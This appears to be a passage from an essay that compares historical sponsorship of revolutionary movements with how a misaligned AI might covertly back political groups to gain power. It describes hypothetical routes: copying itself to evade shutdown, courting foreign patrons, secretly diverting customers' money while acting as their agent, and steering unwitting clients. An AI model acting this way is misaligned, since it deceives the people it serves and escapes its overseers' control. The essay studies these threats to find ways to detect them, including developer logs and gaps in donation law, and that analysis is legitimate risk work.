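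*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) restates the argument but also cites Rose Hadshar's 2023 review, which concluded that nobody can be nearly certain whether power-seeking AI seriously threatens human survival. It also cites a survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, so most thought it less likely. Carlsmith put the chance that such systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%. He also points out that seeking power is different from getting it. A laboratory might notice an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shut the AI down.

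### The AI as a poor movement

An AI in the position of the early Bolsheviks or Nazis would have to win people over and rely on what they gave it. It would need no salary or train fares, and its copies could talk to every sympathiser at any hour. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) cites research that found AI more persuasive than human experts who had an incentive to persuade, although the researchers surveyed for the paper disagreed about which risks this creates.

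The historical movements had places to hide and allies in the state. Lenin lived in Switzerland, where the Tsar's police could watch him but not arrest him. Hitler had sympathetic judges, and Mao had an army and land to feed it. A misaligned AI would have no citizenship and would run on somebody else's computer, and the owner could switch it off without a trial.

A misaligned AI could look for a patron. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI might send its code to foreign governments that have "little to lose and a lot to gain", promising to help them dominate the world. Helphand made the German government a similar offer in 1915. But the patron would own the machines, so the AI would depend on its patron even more than the Chinese Communists depended on Moscow. Its main advantage over an exile is that it could be in many places at once. Carlsmith thinks an AI that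 had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers might be quite difficult to eradicate.

A misaligned AI may start out with a sponsor, unlike a hunted sect. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful, because doing so is profitable. A misaligned AI inside a company would already have computers to run on and an employer that believed the AI was doing its job. This is closer to Hitler's position in 1919, when he was still on the army's payroll.

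### The AI as a sponsor

A sponsor looks for people who already want something useful to it and helps them while hiding its role, so it does not need followers of its own. An AI could do this without being good at persuading crowds.

Unlike a state sponsor, an AI has no territory or soldiers, and it cannot tell the police not to intervene. Germany let Lenin cross its territory by rail, trained Finnish volunteers for years and then landed 10,000 soldiers to help them win. Britain paid Mussolini from a budget so large that nobody noticed.

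A misaligned AI might have a great deal of skilled labour instead. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world might slow them down. Karnofsky estimates in Cold Takes that such computers could run several hundred million copies for about a year.

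*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* doubts that so many new workers would be useful outside certain sectors, or that anyone would know how to manage them. The author is not a specialist, but the doubt is reasonable. This problem matters less in politics, because small movements need few people. The Chinese Communist Party had about 170 members when Moscow was paying nearly all its central office's bills, so even 200 capable assistants would have more than doubled its workforce.

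### The AI as an intermediary

Helphand and Fürstenberg had a company, bank accounts and trading partners. An AI cannot legally own a company or a bank account, but people already give AI agents access to their accounts. An agent that worked for thousands of customers might put a little of their money, or some of its own effort, towards a cause they had not chosen.

This possibility requires the fewest assumptions, because the AI would not first have to make a fortune or win a following. But it is fragile, since the owner can check the accounts or withdraw access. Moscow removed its paymaster in Shanghai after Zhou Enlai found out what he had done with the Comintern's money.

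People could also act as intermediaries for an AI. Karnofsky imagines human allies renting servers and acquiring property for AIs, which would make it hard for the authorities to respond because people would officially own the property. *AI-enabled coups* raises the opposite worry, that somebody might make an AI secretly loyal to them. If investigators discovered that an AI had secretly helped a movement, they would still need to find out whether the AI was serving its own goals or a human sponsor's.

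### Would free labour replace cash?

A misaligned AI's free labour would replace some of the cash a movement needs. In 1921–22 about 26% of the Chinese party's central spending went on printed matter and repairs to its printing shop. An AI could now write, translate and publish the same material for very little. But 57% went on organising workers, and people had to do much of that work in person. The Italian landowners gave the Fascists cars, food and recruits, which writing could not have replaced.

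Free labour could also help a movement raise its own cash. The Nazis' fundraising depended on members who sold stamps, ran insurance schemes and kept accounts, and an AI could do much of the paperwork.

But the movement's opponents could use AI too. If every party has the same cheap assistant, none gains much advantage. An AI would matter as a sponsor only if it worked harder for one side or gave that side something its rivals could not buy.

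Cheap labour also makes the external share very hard to measure. Suppose a party in the invented country from the first section, where an organiser earns 2,000 crowns a year, raises 20,000 crowns. An AI does the work of 50 organisers for it, using computing that costs 1,000 crowns. The AI supplies about 5% of the party's resources if its work is valued at the cost of the computing, but 83% if it is valued at the wages of the people it replaces.

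### Could an AI control its clients better than a state?

Clients have their own aims, and states have often failed to control the people they helped into power. An AI might supervise them better. The Comintern relied on reports from Chinese comrades, who wrote what it wanted to hear. An AI that kept a client's books and answered its letters would see much of what the client was doing. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that AI surveillance would help future dictators with the same problem.

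Punishing a client would be harder for an AI than for a state. Rwanda could back a new rebellion when Kabila turned against it. An AI could stop helping, but the client might switch to another AI.

The client could also threaten to expose the AI. A single public accusation might lead the AI's developer to shut it down or retrain it, whereas the United States survived many public accusations about its secret operations.

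The risk of exposure is a serious problem for the portfolio strategy of backing many groups. Suppose an AI backs 20 groups, and each has a 5% chance of taking power and a 10% chance of exposing the AI. If these chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one group takes power but only a 12% chance that none of them exposes the AI.

The calculation depends on the groups knowing they have a secret helper, but they may not. So many people use AI openly that a party secretary who got unusually good advice would have little reason to be suspicious. Everyone could see that the party was using an AI, and only the AI's purpose would be hidden. A group that didn't know about its sponsor couldn't betray it, but it couldn't knowingly take orders either, so the AI would be limited to steering groups through advice and favouring those whose goals already suited its purpose.

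An AI's influence might last longer than a state's if a client did win. A new government that relied on an AI to run its administration could be as dependent on it as Washington's most loyal clients were on American aid. But the government would also control the police and the power stations, so it could switch the AI off if it found out in time.

### Does the analogy fail?

A sceptic can object that lost wars, hungry cities and frightened elites did more for these movements than any clever adviser could. Picking Hitler and Lenin as examples also ignores the many ambitious people who failed. Hitler and Mussolini had fought in the First World War, as had many of their early followers, whereas an AI has no such experience to share with the people it wants to recruit.

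One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds that evolution has been improving human persuasion for a very long time, so AI should surpass people at persuasion later than at mathematics. The research that Levy and colleagues cite weakens this objection, although winning an argument is much easier than keeping somebody's loyalty for years. Another reader thinks an AI might be a rallying point for discontented people without being a mastermind, but notes that the young technical men most useful to it seem unusually resistant to getting attached to an AI.

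In reply to the argument from luck, the post's author says that Lenin also failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and that an AI could wait too. AI itself may cause a crisis by putting many people out of work. The point about a crisis is fairly strong, but waiting would be harder than the author suggests. The Bolsheviks waited fourteen years, while AI companies release new models every few months. A misaligned AI would have to keep a copy running somewhere or hope that its successors shared its goals. The author also expects an AI to have much faster routes to power than politics, in which case these precedents would matter little.

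The historical cases are therefore poor evidence of how likely an AI takeover is, but they are more useful for working out what an AI would need from people and how people might notice.

### How would anyone notice?

Now that AI makes text so cheap to produce, a party's printed output is a much weaker clue to a hidden patron. Unexplained money and computing power would be better signs, as would generous donors nobody has ever met. But a foreign intelligence service could leave the same traces.

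The best evidence would probably be in the developer's records of what the AI did. These logs are similar to a ministry's ledgers, but they could be read without waiting for a government to lose a war. Developers could also make identical requests on behalf of different political groups and compare the results. If the AI consistently helped one side more, that would be worrying, though the cause might be biased training rather than a plan. These checks would miss a copy of the AI running on someone's private machines.

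Existing laws on political money mostly depend on identifying the person, company or government behind a gift. American law bans foreign nationals from contributing to election campaigns and bans anyone from contributing in another person's name. British parties can accept donations of more than £500 only from permitted donors, such as registered voters and companies doing business in the UK. An AI is not a permitted donor, and a person who passed off its money as their own would probably be breaking the law.

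The US Foreign Agents Registration Act, passed in 1938 largely because of Nazi propaganda, requires people who do political work for a foreign government or other foreign principal to register. It does not obviously cover someone working for an AI with its own goals. The European Union's rules on political advertising require each advertisement to name its sponsor, but it would presumably name the person or company that placed it, even if an AI was behind it.

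Disclosure rules can deter people who want to stay within the law, so they might make it harder for an AI to find respectable allies. But they would have done little to deter the landowners who fed and transported Fascist squads.

They are also poorly suited to free labour. American election law does not count a volunteer's unpaid time as a contribution, but it generally counts services a company provides below the normal price. Regulators would therefore probably value an AI's help at the normal price of the computing. In the invented example, the party would report 1,000 crowns of help, although the same work would have cost 100,000 in wages. If the party had paid the normal price for the AI, it would have no contribution to report, even if the AI had secretly worked much harder for it than for its rivals.
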